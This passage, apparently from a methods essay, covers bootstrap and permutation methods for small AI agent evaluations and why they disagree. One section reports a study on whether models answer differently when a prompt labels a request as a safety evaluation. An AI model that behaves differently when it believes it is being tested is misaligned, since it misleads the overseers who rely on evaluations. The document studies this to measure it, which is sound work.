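| Bias-corrected and accelerated | 0.125 to 0.575 |
| Expanded percentile | 0.05 to 0.675 |
| Bootstrap-t | −0.21 to 0.66 |
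| Wild cluster | 0.07 to 0.67 |
| Welch t, for comparison | 0.07 to 0.73 |

The *basic interval* reflects the percentile interval around the observed contrast. The percentile interval extends 0.225 below the observed contrast of 0.40 and 0.20 above it, so the basic interval extends 0.20 below and 0.225 above. The basic interval is just as narrow as the percentile interval, and for skewed data it is longer on the wrong side. Hesterberg calls it "almost the worst of everything" and advises against using it.

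The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, uses different percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. Here it moves the interval downwards because arm A has one unusually high run and arm B has one unusually low run. It does not correct for dividing by $n$ or for uncertainty in the standard error, so it remains too narrow with few runs. In Indeed's simulation, with at least 100 inputs, BCa made no measurable difference to the interval for accuracy.

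Hesterberg's *expanded percentile* interval corrects for both by taking more extreme percentiles of the same resampled contrasts. With the Welch multiplier, the interval for the invented data runs from roughly the 0.16th to the 99.84th percentile. Hesterberg found that this method had much better coverage than the ordinary percentile interval, though coverage was still poor with five observations.

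#### The bootstrap-t

The *bootstrap-t* measures how far each resampled contrast is from the observed one, in units of that resample's own standard error:

$$t^*=\frac{\text{resampled contrast}-0.40}{\text{standard error in the resample}}.$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the multipliers −1.96 and 1.96. The resulting interval allows for both skewness and an uncertain standard error. In Hesterberg's simulations it had the best overall coverage, and for exponential data it was as accurate with about 100 observations as the t interval was with 5,000.

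With four runs per arm, however, a few resamples can have a very large influence on the interval. Suppose a resample contains rates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in arm A and four rates of 0.80 in arm B. Its contrast is 0.625, only 0.225 above the observed one, but the runs within each arm are so similar that its standard error is 0.048 and $t^*$ is 4.70. This is also the 97.5th percentile of $t^*$, so the lower end of the interval is 0.40 − 4.70 × 0.129, or −0.21. In another 72 resamples, the four runs within each arm have identical rates, so the standard error is zero and $t^*$ is infinite or undefined.

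The bootstrap-t interval is the only one in the table that includes zero. Four runs are too few for the method to estimate skewness reliably, so this isn't strong evidence that the reminder has no effect.

#### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists often use the *wild cluster bootstrap* when they have few clusters. It keeps all eight runs instead of drawing some twice and omitting others. To test for no effect, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean of 0.50 from each run's result, then flips a coin for each run to decide whether to keep that difference or reverse its sign. The 0.10 run therefore either stays at 0.10 or becomes 0.90. If the data are individual rounds, the same flip applies to every round in a run. The evaluator then recalculates the contrast and its standard error.

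Eight runs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. In eight of these combinations, the contrast divided by its standard error is at least as far from zero as the observed 3.10, so the p-value is 8/256, or 0.031. The interval in the table contains every effect size that the same test does not reject at the 5% level.

This procedure avoids resamples with no variation, but flipping signs assumes that a run is as likely to be a given distance above its arm's mean as below it. The rates in arm A, three low and one high, don't look symmetric, though four runs are too few to be sure.

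For an evaluation with about four runs per arm, the Welch interval is a reasonable default. It is simple, corrects both causes of narrowness, and has assumptions that are easy to state. The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results, because the lower end of the interval can range from −0.21 to 0.20 depending on the method.

### Coverage in small language-model evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well intervals work when a benchmark has few questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating an average as normally distributed. In their simplest simulation, a model answered 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem covered the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, both these intervals and bootstrap intervals had coverage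 well below the nominal level.

The results apply most directly to evaluations with one yes-or-no outcome per run, such as whether the pool collapsed. If the pool survives in all four runs of an arm, every bootstrap resample has a collapse rate of zero, so the interval for that arm has no width. The usual normal interval also has no width, because its standard error is zero. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues found to perform well for independent yes-or-no results, extends from 0 to 0.49, so four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of nearly one half.

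Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in related groups, just as rounds are grouped into runs. Intervals based on standard errors adjusted for clustering still had poor coverage in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same model and assumptions that the analysis used. In further simulations with different true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem. The comparison did not include resampling by run with a t correction, so it does not show that every non-Bayesian method fails.

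One paper found no problem with the cluster bootstrap, but its simulations had at least 100 inputs. It reports that Field and Welsh (2007) used far fewer clusters and found that the method consistently underestimated variance. The two findings are compatible, since the factor $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ is 0.995 with 100 clusters and 0.866 with four.

### When the outcome is rare

The bootstrap-t can also fail with more than four units if the outcome is rare. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, in two wordings each. They presented each wording in three ways, as part of an evaluation, as a message from a live user and as a standalone request, and each model answered every version seven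 times. Each model therefore gave 840 responses, but these came from only 20 independent items.

Burnat and Davidson tested whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes how it responds to the evaluation label. They compared the base and assistant versions of OLMo-3 with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a response, and clustered the standard errors by item. For harmful answers, the estimated change was −0.988 with a standard error of 0.440. The ordinary test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, gave a p-value of 0.025.

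They then resampled the 20 items 1,000 times, keeping all 84 responses to each item together, and used the studentised bootstrap, the testing counterpart of the bootstrap-t. The p-value rose to 0.18. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods gave similar p-values, 0.050 and 0.062.

The assistant model gave 48 harmful answers in 840 responses. They were concentrated in eight items, with 29 coming from a single item. A random draw of 20 items omits that item about 36% of the time. Some resamples therefore have almost no harmful answers from the assistant, and the regression can't estimate a stable standard error from them. Burnat and Davidson excluded 26 resamples in which the regression produced no estimate. Among the rest, the median standard error was 0.42, but in a quarter of them it was 0.73 or higher.

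Burnat and Davidson attribute the p-value of 0.18 to this instability and keep 0.025 as their main result. They point out that 99.5% of the resamples gave an estimate with the same sign. The instability is a good reason to distrust the 0.18, but it does not make the 0.025 reliable. That p-value applies a large-sample approximation to 20 items and uses a standard error from the same few harmful answers. Like a percentile interval, the agreement in sign does not account for uncertainty in the spread.

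A simpler comparison is a sign-flip test within the assistant model, which doesn't require estimating a standard error. Six items had fewer harmful answers under the evaluation label than under the live-user label, 14 were tied and none had more. The test on those six differences gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. This is modest evidence that the label affects the assistant model, but it doesn't test whether training caused the effect. A firmer answer would require more items that sometimes produce harmful answers.

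### Mixed-effects and hierarchical models

Instead of reducing each run to one number, an evaluator can model all the rounds and include the runs in the model. A *mixed-effects model* for the invented data could be

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij})=\mu_{\text{arm}}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the agent over-harvests in round $j$ of run $i$, $\mu$ is the typical log-odds in that arm and $u_i$ is the run's own deviation. The model estimates one variance, $\tau^2$, instead of a separate effect for each run.

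These models are useful when the design is more complicated than two arms of equal runs. They can allow for runs of different lengths, differences between tasks, and scores with more than two levels. An article from tidyverse, a collection of packages for the programming language R, uses one to compare three language models on 25 coding questions. Each language model answered every question three times, and a grader marked the answers incorrect, partially correct or correct. The statistical model gives each question its own difficulty, so the evaluator can also see which questions were hardest.

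In that example, all three language models answer the same questions, so allowing for question difficulty removes noise from the comparison. In the invented evaluation, each run belongs to only one arm, so allowing for differences between runs correctly makes the contrast less certain.

With few runs, the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model above assumes that the run deviations are normal with the same spread in both arms, and it does not account for streaks of over-harvesting. Eight runs also give a poor estimate of $\tau^2$, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors does not account for that uncertainty. For this reason, Burnat and Davidson chose not to use a mixed-effects model for their main analysis of 20 items, but they plan to use one as a check when they have 480 items.

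#### What a prior adds

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* has the same structure but adds a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The resulting distribution for the effect accounts for uncertainty in $\tau$. The results are also easier to interpret, since a 95% *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the effect, given the model and the prior.

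A Bayesian interval can use only the information about how much runs vary that is in the data and the prior. If the run rates are normal with equal spread in both arms, the standard non-informative prior gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.72, the same as an ordinary t interval. If the evaluator knew from hundreds of earlier runs that the spread was exactly what these eight suggest, the interval would narrow to 0.15 to 0.65. The evaluator would then need to show that the earlier runs used a similar agent and game, because the improvement would come from them.

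A default prior can also be unsuitable for a particular evaluation. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions, a parameter $d$ controls how alike the answers in a group are, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$. Their prior for $d$ gives a probability of only about 3 in 10,000 to correlations below 0.11, the estimate for the invented data. That prior may suit repeated attempts at the same question, where correlations of 0.5 or more are common. Using it for rounds within a run would mean assuming that runs differ greatly, and data from eight runs might not be enough to correct that assumption.

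An interval from a model can also be too narrow. Burnat and Davidson fitted a Bayesian model in which each item had its own overall tendency to produce harmful answers. Its 95% interval for the effect of training was −1.80 to −0.51, whereas their main regression implies about −1.85 to −0.13. They attribute the narrower interval partly to the model's assumptions and partly to a computational shortcut that understates the probability of extreme values in small samples. The model also assumes that the evaluation label has the same effect on the log-odds for every item. If that effect varies between items, the interval omits that source of uncertainty.

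An evaluator who uses such a model with few runs should report the prior for the variation between runs and repeat the analysis with a wider prior and a narrower one. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the prior more than on the runs.

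## Why the bootstrap and the permutation test disagree

For the invented data, the percentile interval of 0.175 to 0.60 excludes zero, but the exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.057. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same eight run rates and the same contrast of 0.40. The results can disagree because they come from different procedures. A 95% interval is sure to exclude zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, as many evaluators expect, only if both come from the same procedure.

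### Two distributions from the same runs

A permutation test shuffles the labels among the eight rates to show which contrasts would arise if the labels made no difference, so its contrasts centre on zero. The bootstrap keeps the labels and resamples the runs within each arm to show how the estimate would vary, so its contrasts centre on the observed value of 0.40.

The bootstrap and the permutation test often lead to the same conclusion. In Hesterberg's example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and ten of channels that cost extra. The basic channels had 2.34 more minutes of commercials per half-hour. The two-sided permutation p-value was 0.01, and the bootstrap percentile interval ran from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes.

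With only four runs per arm, the permutation and bootstrap distributions can have very different widths. In the invented data, the standard deviation is 0.193 for the shuffled contrasts and 0.112 for the bootstrap contrasts, so the observed contrast is 2.1 standard deviations from zero by the first and 3.6 by the second.

The bootstrap's known narrowness explains only a little of this gap, since the ordinary standard error is still only 0.129. Most of the gap arises because the permutation test pools all eight rates. Under its null hypothesis that the reminder has no effect, the distance between the two arms is part of the ordinary variation between runs. The squared distances of the eight rates from their overall mean add up to 0.52, of which 0.32 comes from the distance between the arm means. Without that 0.32, the shuffled contrasts would have a standard deviation of 0.120.

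Pooling matters much less in large evaluations. With 100 runs per arm and a contrast two standard errors from zero, the difference between the arms would contribute only about 2% of the total variation.

### The permutation interval

An evaluator can also build an interval from the permutation test itself. The *permutation interval* is the set of effect sizes that the test does not reject. To find it for the invented data, the evaluator does the following:

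1. Choose a trial effect, such as 0.20.
2. Subtract it from every run in arm B. If 0.20 is the true effect, the two arms should now differ only by chance.
3. Run the exact permutation test on the adjusted rates.
4. Keep the trial effect if the p-value is above 0.05.
5. Repeat for other trial effects.

| Trial effect | Splits at least as extreme, of 70 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2 | 0.029 |
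| −0.10 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.286 |
| 0.40 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.286 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.086 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.029 |

The test rejects a trial effect only if subtracting it from the B runs leaves the two arms completely separated. For trial effects below −0.10, every adjusted B run is higher than every A run, and for those above 0.70, every adjusted B run is lower. The permutation interval is therefore −0.10 to 0.70, which includes zero because the test did not reject zero.

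#### Why the confidence is 97.1%

The p-value moves in steps as the trial effect changes, so no interval for these data has exactly 95% confidence. If no rates are tied, the test rejects the true effect in 2 of the 70 equally likely splits, so the interval's confidence level is 68/70, or 97.1%.

The next lower confidence level is 94.3%, which the evaluator gets by also rejecting effects with a p-value of 4/70. That interval runs from 0.10 to 0.70 and excludes zero. Moving from slightly more than 95% confidence to slightly less raises the lower end by 0.20, which is half the observed contrast. The disagreement in the invented data is about as small as it can be with eight runs.

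Glazer and Stark (2024), in *Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Sets*, illustrate the steps with two samples, the whole numbers from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9, whose means differ by 5. The same procedure gives a permutation interval of 2.5 to 7.5, compared with a t interval of 2.7 to 7.3 and a percentile interval of 3.2 to 6.8. All three exclude zero, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.008, but the percentile interval is much narrower than the other two.

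The steps can also cause errors in software. Several published search methods assume that the p-value changes smoothly and crosses 0.05 at only one point on each side. Glazer and Stark point out that it may jump past 0.05 or equal 0.05 over a range of effects. In the second case, the search can stop at the wrong end of the range and report an interval that is too short.

When there are too many splits to list, an evaluator can use a random sample of them. Glazer and Stark show that the same sample can be reused to test every trial effect, because the interval's coverage depends only on how often the test rejects the true effect. *Confidence regions for univariate and multivariate data using permutation tests* proves a similar guarantee for a difference between two means, with coverage of at least the stated level.

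#### Evidence from cluster trials

Cluster randomised trials assign whole clinics, schools or villages to a treatment, much as an evaluator assigns whole runs to an arm. Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming (2021), in *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals*, simulated such trials with few clusters and two outcomes. Two separate 95% intervals should both contain their true values about 90% of the time. In one set of simulations, permutation intervals did so 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for intervals from the usual model-based standard errors. The permutation intervals were also 11% wider for one outcome and 22% wider for the other.

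#### The assumption of a constant effect

Subtracting the same number from every B run assumes that the effect is the same size in every run. Hesterberg objects that the test is wrong if this assumption is false, so he lists confidence intervals among the things permutation tests cannot provide.

The invented data give the objection some support. If the reminder lowered every run's rate by 0.60, the B run at 0.50 would have had a rate of −0.10 with the reminder, which is impossible. The A run at 0.60 sets a stricter limit, because its rate without the reminder could not have exceeded 1.00, so a constant effect cannot exceed 0.40. Effects in the part of the permutation interval above 0.40 are possible only if the reminder helps some runs more than others.

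Glazer and Stark cite work by Caughey and colleagues that partly answers the objection. Even when the effect varies between units, a test of a constant shift still gives information about the largest or smallest effect. Whether the interval contains zero does not depend on the constant-shift assumption, because testing an effect of zero requires no subtraction.

### The intervals side by side

| Method | Unit | Interval for the contrast | Width |
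|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | Round | 0.26 to 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Percentile bootstrap | Run | 0.175 to 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Welch t | Run | 0.07 to 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Permutation | Run | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.80 |

The round-level interval is the narrowest because it treats rounds within a run as independent, although they share the same chance events. The percentile interval correctly resamples whole runs, but it is too narrow with four runs per arm. The t interval corrects for that and still excludes zero, so narrowness alone cannot explain the conflict with the permutation test. The t interval also assumes that run rates are roughly normal, and that assumption can make a contrast of 0.40 stronger evidence against zero than the permutation test's count of 70 splits can.

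The ends of the permutation interval, −0.10 and 0.70, are also the lowest and highest contrasts that the bootstrap can produce. With four runs per arm, the test rejects a trial effect only under complete separation, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest B rate minus the highest A rate. The bootstrap produces the same value when it draws the lowest B run four times and the highest A run four times. The percentile interval leaves out the outer 5% of the bootstrap contrasts, while the permutation interval covers their full range.

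With four runs per arm, the percentile interval therefore always lies within the permutation interval. The percentile interval can exclude zero when the permutation test does not reject, but it always excludes zero when the test does reject.

Such disagreements should be common. If run rates are normal with equal spread and the reminder has no effect, the percentile interval excludes zero in about 14% of evaluations and the permutation test rejects in about 3%, so they disagree in about 11%. If the true effect is 0.40, they disagree in roughly a third of evaluations. So a disagreement alone is weak evidence about whether an effect exists.

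### Complete separation

If every run in one arm has a higher rate than every run in the other, every bootstrap contrast has the same sign, so the percentile interval excludes zero. The permutation p-value is also at its minimum, but that minimum depends on the number of runs.

With three runs per arm, 2 of the 20 possible splits separate the arms completely. If the condition has no effect and no runs are tied, complete separation happens 10% of the time, and the percentile interval always excludes zero when it does. The interval's false positive rate is therefore at least 10%, and the true rate is higher because the interval can also exclude zero when the arms overlap slightly. For normal data with equal spread, the rate is about 18%.

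With three runs per arm, the permutation test never rejects at the 5% level, however large the effect, so it disagrees with the bootstrap whenever the arms separate. Zheng and colleagues found a drift difference of 1.71 in their three-run side experiment, which was large for their study but not significant.

This cause of disagreement disappears with four runs per arm. Complete separation then occurs by chance in 2 of 70 splits, or 2.9%, and is evidence of an effect under both methods.

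### Many pairs, few changes

A similar conflict can arise in an evaluation with many tasks if only a few turn out differently under the two conditions. For example, an evaluator might have 14 matched pairs where most differences are zero and all the non-zero ones favour the same condition.

Each bootstrap resample draws 14 pairs with replacement. Its mean is zero only if it misses all the non-zero pairs. With $k$ of them, the probability of that is

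$$\left(1-\frac{k}{14}\right)^{14}.$$

When all $k$ non-zero differences have the same sign, the 95% percentile interval excludes zero if the probability that a bootstrap resample contains only zero differences is below 2.5%. The sign-flip test can use only the $k$ non-zero differences, so its two-sided p-value is $2/2^k$.

| Non-zero differences, all of one sign | Chance that a resample misses them all | Percentile interval excludes zero? | Sign-flip p-value |
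|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% | No | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.4% | No | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9% | Yes | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.2% | Yes | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.04% | Yes | 0.031 |

The interval excludes zero from four such differences, but the test rejects only from six. With four or five, the two methods must disagree.

The bootstrap is the less reliable method here. If a condition has no effect and four tasks change at random, all four changes will point the same way with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. The percentile interval will exclude zero whenever they do.

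Adding tasks does not resolve the disagreement if their results never change. With nine or more pairs, four differences of one sign are always enough for the percentile interval to exclude zero, whether there are 14 tasks or 1,400. An evaluator with hundreds of tasks may therefore see this conflict and wrongly rule out a small sample as the cause, because the relevant sample size is the number of tasks that changed.

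### Unequal spread

The bootstrap keeps each arm's spread separate, while the permutation test pools the arms. If the arms have different numbers of runs and one varies more than the other, the two methods can disagree in either direction.

The earlier example of unequal arms had 10 runs of a new agent and 40 of a standard one. Suppose the observed contrast between them is 0.15. The table gives approximate results for two patterns of spread.

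| Standard deviation of the 10 runs | Standard deviation of the 40 runs | Percentile interval | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.33 | about 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.26 | about 0.13 |

When the smaller arm varies more, the permutation test rejects even though the bootstrap interval contains zero, and the reverse happens when the larger arm varies more. In both cases the bootstrap is more accurate about the average effect, because shuffling divides each arm's variance by the other arm's number of runs.

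Hesterberg encountered this in practice while teaching at a Swiss pharmaceutical company that was considering a cheaper measurement procedure. The company expected the new procedure to vary more and would accept that if its average was the same. A test that pooled data from the two procedures would have been unsuitable, because their variances would differ even if their means were equal. An evaluator who wants to replace an agent with a cheaper but more erratic one has the same problem.

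As Hesterberg points out, this cause applies only if the spreads would differ even when the means were equal. Different spreads in the observed runs are not enough to establish that, because an arm with a low mean may also have a low spread. Over-harvesting rates close to zero vary little because they cannot fall below zero.

Studentising the test usually brings its result closer to that of the bootstrap interval, and an evaluator can also compute a permutation interval from the studentised test. *Studentized Permutation Method for Comparing Restricted Mean Survival Times with Small Sample* (2021) tried this on simulated survival data with nine combinations of sample sizes. The ordinary large-sample intervals covered the true difference too rarely, especially in small samples. The permutation-based intervals covered it close to 95% of the time throughout, though slightly less often than they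 should in some settings with groups of 24 and 16 patients.

### Unequal numbers of runs

Unequal arm sizes also make the distribution of shuffled contrasts asymmetric, even if the arms have the same spread. The two-sided p-value then depends on how the evaluator defines it.

One definition of the two-sided p-value counts every split whose contrast is at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. Hesterberg instead calculates a p-value for each direction and doubles the smaller. The two definitions give the same result for a difference in means when both arms have the same number of runs. With four runs in one arm and three in the other, and every score in one arm above every score in the other, the first definition gives 1/35 (0.029) and the second gives 2/35 (0.057).

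Hirota and colleagues had these run counts when they compared ring and rearranged connections. The variation in local agreement across the group averaged 0.637 in the ring and 0.000 after rearrangement, with a percentile interval of 0.518 to 0.772 for the difference. Their p-value of 0.029 and the interval both reject a difference of zero. The p-value would have been 0.057 under Hesterberg's definition, and a reader might have thought that the methods disagreed about one of the clearest differences in the study.

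### Comparisons that do not match

Some disagreements arise because the analyst changed something besides the method between the two calculations. This can easily happen when the interval and the p-value come from different programs or different stages of a project.

The most serious change is to use a different unit for each method. If an evaluator resampled rounds for the interval but permuted runs for the test, the invented data would give an interval of 0.26 to 0.54 and a p-value of 0.057. Both methods would still give an estimate of 0.40, because averaging over rounds and averaging over runs give the same contrast when all runs have the same length. The evaluator therefore could not detect the error from the output.

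A change in weighting is easier to spot because it usually changes the estimate. Suppose the pool in the worst run of arm A had collapsed after 5 rounds, 3 of them over-harvested. The run's rate would still be 0.60 and the average of the four rates 0.30. But the ratio of totals would fall to 15/65, or 0.23, and the contrast based on it would rise from 0.40 to 0.47. If the bootstrap used one contrast and the permutation test used the other, their results would be about different quantities.

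A one-sided test can also appear to conflict with a two-sided interval. When Zheng and colleagues extended their study to five more models, the average effect of interaction was positive for all five, and a one-sided sign test gave a p-value of 0.031. The two-sided p-value, 0.063, is the one to compare with an ordinary 95% interval, which is also two-sided.

Correcting for multiple tests can also make the two methods disagree. Hirota and colleagues corrected their p-values for testing several contrasts but left their percentile intervals unadjusted, and they warn that the intervals are not inversions of the corrected tests. With three contrasts, their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so 0.03 becomes 0.09 while its interval stays the same. Watson and colleagues developed permutation intervals that include the correction. In their simulations with three outcomes, the most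 efficient version produced intervals 10% to 50% wider than the uncorrected ones.

### FIRE

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, report a clear example of the conflict. They studied coding agents that solve most of a task and then spoil the result. One agent built a working server and checked that it responded, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the grader found nothing running. Agarwal and Jain wrote "runtime policies" that detect such situations and insert an instruction when they arise, for example to restart the server in a separate session.

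The experiment included a sham version to test whether the content of the instruction mattered or whether any interruption would help. The sham interrupted the agent at the same moments with a general request to review its work. Both versions ran on 14 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two attempts per task. The agent passed 17 of 28 attempts with the real policies and 10 of 28 with the sham, a difference of 25.0 percentage points.

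Agarwal and Jain averaged the two attempts at each task and treated the 14 tasks as the independent units in both calculations. The percentile interval is 7.1 to 46.4 points, but the sign-flip p-value is 0.061.

That p-value is close to 2/32, or 0.0625, which five non-zero differences of the same sign would give. The small gap could arise because the researchers sampled 100,000 random sign combinations instead of using all of them. That exactly five tasks differed, all in the same direction, is an inference from the published totals, but the interval supports it. If two tasks gained two successes each and three tasks gained one each, the total gain would be seven successes, as observed, and the percentile interval would also be 7.1 to 46.4.

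The same reasoning fits two of the other comparisons in the study.

| Real policies compared with | Difference, in points | Percentile interval | Reported p-value | A pattern that fits | p-value for that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham interruption | 25.0 | 7.1 to 46.4 | 0.061 | Two tasks gain 2 successes, three gain 1 | 0.0625 |
| No intervention | 21.4 | 7.1 to 35.7 | 0.032 | Six tasks gain 1 success | 0.031 |
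| Instruction to verify every task | 21.4 | 7.1 to 39.3 | 0.064 | One task gains 2 successes, four gain 1 | 0.0625 |

These patterns reproduce the published intervals to within resampling error, but others are possible. Eight non-zero differences, one of them in the opposite direction, could also give a p-value of 0.0625 for the first comparison. The upper end of its interval would then be about 42.9, which is a slightly worse match.

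If the patterns are right, the agent passed 11 of 28 attempts in each of the last two comparison arms, and the p-values differ only because the successes were spread differently across tasks. Small improvements on six tasks give p = 0.031, while improvements on five tasks with the same total give p = 0.0625. Treating the second comparison as established and the third as unproven would put far too much weight on one task.

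The sham comparison's p-value falls below 0.05, to 0.046, when it includes 16 additional tasks to which the policies did not apply. This probably doesn't strengthen the evidence for the policies, because the real policies never intervened on those tasks and the sham used the same rules for when to intervene. The p-value fell because the real-policy arm passed two more attempts on those tasks, presumably by chance.

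A smaller experiment in the same study shows the limits of the sign-flip test more clearly. Agarwal and Jain tested the policy about keeping servers running on seven tasks, with three attempts at each. One model's successes rose from 7 of 21 to 19 of 21, an increase of 57 percentage points. The exact p-value is still 0.063, because only five tasks improved and the other two were already perfect. Another model's successes rose from 11 to 19, with improvements in four tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.125. A percentile interval would exclude zero in both cases.

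The disagreement shows that the evidence comes from very few tasks, not that the policies fail. Those tasks may also be less independent than the analysis assumes, because several share a policy. Of the seven extra successes over the sham, four came from tasks about keeping servers running and two from tasks about preserving a damaged database. Supporting a claim about runtime policies in general would require testing more kinds of policy as well as more tasks.

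### SocCogEval

Two conflicts in Zheng and colleagues' study have a different cause. Besides the arms described earlier, the study has a baseline in which the agents received no briefing and never spoke to each other. This baseline has only three runs per scenario.

| Contrast in personality drift | Runs | Estimate | Percentile interval | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing alone minus baseline, grants scenario | 5 and 3 | −0.425 | −0.825 to −0.050 | 0.125 |
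| Briefing and conversation minus baseline, retraining scenario | 8 and 3 | +0.646 | 0.221 to 1.078 | 0.0545 |

The smallest attainable p-value is below 0.02 for both contrasts, so it does not explain the disagreement. The reported 0.125 corresponds to 7 of 56 splits, and 0.0545 to 9 of 165. With 8 of 165, the second p-value would have been 0.048.

The three-run baseline is a more likely cause, because the percentile interval is too narrow with so few runs. In a rough calculation, this narrowness is enough to explain both conflicts. Zheng and colleagues list the score of every run in the larger arms, and the width of each published interval implies the spread of the baseline. Correcting for the number of runs and using the Welch multiplier gives intervals of about −1.05 to 0.20 for the first contrast and −0.01 to 1.31 for the second. Both now include zero, the second only just, in line with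 the p-values of 0.125 and 0.0545.

Zheng and colleagues' original analysis also compared individual agents, which gives p-values of 0.014 and 0.002 for the same two contrasts. These p-values agree with the percentile intervals, but the agreement is misleading because the agent-level tests use the wrong unit of analysis.

The second contrast also underlies one of three conditions that the researchers require before calling an effect positive. They report that the original agent-level analysis meets this condition. The run-level percentile interval would also meet it, but the run-level permutation test narrowly fails to reject zero. Their main comparison, between briefed agents that talked and briefed agents that did not, does not use the three-run baseline. Its interval and run-level p-value agree in both scenarios.

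### From symptom to cause

An evaluator can use the following table to look for the cause of a disagreement. Several causes may apply at once, as they do for the invented data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interval excludes zero, test does not reject, three runs per arm | The p-value cannot fall below 0.10 | The number of possible splits |
| Interval excludes zero, test does not reject, four to ten runs in an arm | The percentile interval is too narrow, or the p-value moves in large steps | The t interval, the permutation interval and the next p-value down |
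| Interval excludes zero, test does not reject, many matched tasks | Only four or five tasks changed | The number and signs of the non-zero differences |
| Interval excludes zero, test does not reject, unequal arms | The larger arm varies more, or the smaller arm has very few runs | The spread of each arm, and a studentised test |
| Test rejects, interval contains zero, unequal arms | The smaller arm varies more | The spread of each arm, and a studentised test |
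| Test rejects, interval contains zero, equal arms | The test is one-sided or shuffles rounds, or a bootstrap-t interval is unstable | The direction of the test, the unit it shuffles, and the range of standard errors across resamples |
| The two methods start from different estimates | Different run summaries or weights | Whether each run counts equally in both |
| The estimates match, but one method gives far stronger evidence | One method counts rounds or agents and the other counts runs | The number of units in each calculation |
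| Interval excludes zero, corrected p-value is above 0.05 | The correction for multiple tests applies only to the p-value | The uncorrected p-value, or a corrected interval |

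## Reporting a contrast when the methods disagree

When a bootstrap interval excludes zero but a permutation test does not reject the null hypothesis, the evaluator has to decide what to claim. Researchers handled this disagreement in at least four ways in 2026.

### Which result leads

Mouseli and Moayedi, whose agents moved files while the locks on them changed, treat their intervals as the main summary and report sign-flip tests beside them. Their stated reason is that, with few events, a percentile interval can exclude zero when the test does not reject. That is a weak argument for the interval, which tends to be the less reliable method when events are few. A better argument is that they wanted to know how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from writing it and how much from keeping it in the prompt. A non-significant test of the second effect would not have distinguished a tiny effect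 from a poorly measured one, but an interval could put an upper limit on its size. They had 500 runs per condition for that comparison, so the percentile interval's tendency to be too narrow hardly mattered.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, which examines errors in the grading of customer-service agents, uses a t interval over tasks and treats permutation tests only as cross-checks. Because the same interval gives both the size of an effect and the decision about it, the two cannot conflict. This works well with the study's 30 tasks, but with four runs per arm, a t interval depends much more on the assumption that run summaries are normally distributed.

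The same study shows why an interval that excludes zero may not be enough. Translating only the agent's tool descriptions into Chinese reduced the share of stalled runs by 1.11 percentage points more than translating all of its documents (95% interval 0.36 to 1.86). The study does not present this as a finding, because the two arms came from different periods and the design had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference this small. Significant estimates from studies with such low power are usually too large.

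Agarwal and Jain, who tested runtime policies for coding agents, report both methods and explicitly decline to pick the more favourable one. They named their primary contrast in advance, but not which method would decide it. They call the result unsettled in the text, but the heading above it says that the policy text drives the gain. Other evidence supports that heading, since agents took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real policies and 13 of 24 with the sham. Still, without a rule for combining the two methods, researchers can report both and put the stronger reading in a heading.

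In their experiment with two servers, Ezaki and colleagues kept the method they had fixed for each stage, using bootstrap intervals for the earlier stages and exact sign-flip tests for the last two. They did not recompute the early results with the later method, but added sign tests as a common check. In one early contrast, a description of how a failed server could recover made GPT-6 Luna's agents more likely to try it, with a 99.17% bootstrap interval of 1.4 to 12.5 points. However, only six of the 12 matched differences were non-zero, and the sign test gave p = 0.19 after correction for six contrasts. The interval remains the official result, but readers can see that the sign test gives weaker support. Keeping the fixed method prevents anyone from choosing one to suit the data, although an early finding may not meet the standard applied to a later one.

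The evaluator could also base the decision on the exact permutation test, which makes most sense when conditions were assigned at random and there are few runs. For example, the evaluator could list eight time slots and draw lots for the four that get the reminder. The draw alone then guarantees the test's false positive rate, whatever the distribution of the run rates. With four runs per arm, neither a t interval nor a bootstrap interval offers that guarantee. Drawing lots also takes almost no effort, and it prevents a gradual change in the provider's model from systematically favouring one arm. The evaluator should still report an estimate and an interval.

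### A working rule

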